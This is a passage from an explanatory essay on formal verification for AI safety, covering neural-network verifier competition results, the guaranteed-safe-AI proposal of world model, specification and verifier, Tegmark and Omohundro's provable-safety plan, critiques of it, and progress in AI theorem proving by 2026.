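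The ranges tend to become too wide. If a later neuron subtracts that same output from itself, the result is always 0, but simple range arithmetic gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Better verifiers track how the quantities are related. They also split a problem into cases, such as whether a neuron is on or off, but each split can double the number of cases.

Researchers compare verifiers at a yearly competition. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from the eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The table gives some results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

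| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

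The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero, and the networks take only two inputs. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. The two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, had fewer than 80,000 because their designers kept them shallow and narrow.

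Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for these tools. The competition results support this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to models only as large as GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. In one test, it confirmed this for 40 percent of samples. The method relies on a safety factor that the researchers appear to have checked by sampling, so the results are good evidence but not strict proofs.

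Often a proof attempt fails because the statement is false. No tool proved any of the 45 statements about traffic signs, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One of the competition's networks classifies 57 percent of images correctly in a standard ten-class test, on which ordinary networks exceed 95 percent. Verification confirms that the network's answer is both correct and stable for only 35 percent of the images.

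The collision-avoidance networks show that people can prove claims about an AI system's behavior when its inputs are few and have a clear meaning. Their five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, so it is easy to state formally that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to a chatbot. Some recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Another network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The researchers rephrased a sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box around the lists, and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers all the rephrasings they tried, but a new one might fall outside the box. The proof also does not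 cover the network that turns sentences into numbers. A counterexample might be a point that no sentence produces.

Stability is often undesirable in a language model. Adding "not" to an instruction is a small change that should produce a very different response. Stability also doesn't guarantee safety, because a model that always gives the same dangerous advice is stable.

These proofs also depend on more unproved software than a proof in Coq or Lean. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to provide a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check. Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact. Hatfield-Dodds calls conclusions based on that assumption "completely irrelevant". That seems too strong for inputs far from a boundary between two classes, where tiny errors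 don't change the classification, but an attacker would look for inputs near the boundary.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using three components to guarantee what an AI system does to the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least gives a reliable bound on the probability that it doesn't.

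Suppose an AI system chooses the hourly dose for a drug pump. The world model is that a patient's body removes between 10 and 20 percent of the drug each hour. The specification is that the body never contains more than 100 milligrams. If it contains at most 100 milligrams now, at most 90 will be left in an hour, so a dose of up to 10 is safe then. By induction, the amount never exceeds 100 milligrams if it starts at 100 or less and no hourly dose is above 10. The verifier only has to reject larger doses, so nobody needs to understand how the AI system works.

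Suppose a patient with kidney disease removes only 5 percent of the drug an hour. With 10 milligrams every hour, the amount in the body gradually rises towards 200 milligrams, twice the limit. The proof is still valid, but the world model does not describe this patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks low, one that experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one proved to follow from the laws of physics ranks higher still. They rank specifications in the same way, up to one that encodes everything people might want in every context. They also give a bound for when the world model may be wrong. If the probability of error is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps.

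They admit that some specifications are very hard to write. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. A specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop their approach.

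Tegmark and Omohundro propose a more radical plan, in which processors would refuse to run any program without a proof that it meets the required specification. They expect the most powerful programs that pass to be conventional code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs, while people stayed in charge of the specifications.

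They argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough, because a computer has finitely many states. For any precise safety property, either there is a proof that the computer never violates it or there is some way to make the computer violate it, which a capable adversary may find. This argument is correct for the computer itself, although the proof could be impossibly long. It does not extend to the world around the computer, because nobody can list all the world's possible states.

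### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches the real world, and argues that it would be better to ask directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a doctor who reads the pump's world model can see the 10 percent and ask about patients with kidney disease.

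This is much harder where nobody knows the rules. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Omohundro has since replied to critics that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. That is probably close enough for this purpose, but nobody can calculate from the laws of physics what a virus will do to a person. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a stripped-down genome. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, each far more complicated. Biologists therefore use approximations tested by experiment, and a proof that uses one is only as reliable as the experiments.

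Claims about an AI system's effects on society are even harder to formalize. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads voters depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and even a true statement can mislead out of context.

A good model also needs data about the present state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on what human cells are like. They propose inferring such facts from observations and allowing for the uncertainty. The amount of data could be enormous. A 2024 map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole brain, took up 1.4 petabytes.

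Some safety claims about DNA synthesis machines are much easier to prove than others. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make only DNA that is provably safe for humans, which would require solving much of biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This could be stated as a theorem about text, that no sequence the machine produces contains any sequence on a given list. Such a theorem could be proved today and would be useful, although it would not stop someone from joining short fragments ordered separately or designing a pathogen that is not on the list.

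The same difference exists even within software. People can prove that a program resists attack, because the specification is about that program. Proving that an AI agent never harms other computers is much harder. The agent might send an ordinary database query that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule this out, the world model would have to include that server's code. A sandbox avoids the problem by blocking the query, but blocking everything the agent sends would leave it with little use.

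A world model can allow for ignorance by permitting a range of behaviour, as the pump's model does for different patients. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for people, whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly. But a wide enough range makes most useful claims unprovable. If pedestrians may do anything, including jump in front of a car, no moving car can be proved safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switching to a simpler backup system if they don't. Such monitoring would help the patient with kidney disease if the pump could measure the drug in the blood.

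Proponents of safety proofs also argue that any AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so models accurate enough for a proof must be possible. This is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every route in advance, while a dangerous plan needs only one route that works, and whoever carries it out can correct mistakes along the way.

Even a proof based on a perfect world model applies only to the machine it describes. The owner of a DNA synthesiser has no easy way to confirm that its circuits match the ones in the proof. For remote AI models, zero-knowledge proofs can show which model produced an answer without anyone having to inspect the computer, but they can't show what else the company is running.

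### Omohundro's forecast and the events of 2026

Omohundro's main reply to critics is that engineers should design systems so that people can verify them, instead of trying to verify existing ones. This is good advice for conventional software, and the seL4 team followed it. For neural networks, it currently means accepting much lower accuracy. Engineers also can't apply it to the people a DNA synthesiser's products might infect, only to the synthesiser itself.

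The other reply was that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro suspected that automated theorem proving was about to be transformed. Omohundro later cited experts who expected AI to match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. That forecast was right and, if anything, too cautious. By early December 2026, AI agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, written the proofs for the xv6 kernel and played a large part in proving the Riemann hypothesis.

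Critics had mostly accepted that AI would get better at proofs, but doubted that it would help as much with specifications and world models. So far the evidence on specifications is mixed. Agents often wrote better specifications than people for short programming exercises, but on xv6 they needed people to choose the right abstractions. AI has also improved the tools for verifying networks. Two researchers had Claude write most of a verifier called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It decided 3,108 of the 3,373 statements in the main part, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no recorded errors. But it still works on the same small networks and proves the same kinds of statement as earlier verifiers.

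The strongest AI systems are still neural networks, not the verified code that Tegmark and Omohundro expected to replace them. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete at the things machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that networks are special only in how they learn, so conventional code could do the same job just as fast once someone extracts what the network learned. But a language model has learned an enormous number of facts and habits, and a proof about the extracted code would still need a specification of what counts as a good answer.

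Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people could avoid the risks by building only verified tools and no agents. Someone could ask a tool which action to take next, carry out that action automatically, and repeat. The tool would then be working as an agent, even if its code fully met its specification.

Proofs that take less work to write make it practical to verify much more of the software around AI models, including sandboxes, network limits and encryption. They also make it easier to try out a world model, because an agent can quickly show what follows from it. But proofs do not provide the measurements a world model needs. Even if an agent could verify the pump in a minute, somebody would still have to measure how quickly each patient's body removes the drug.
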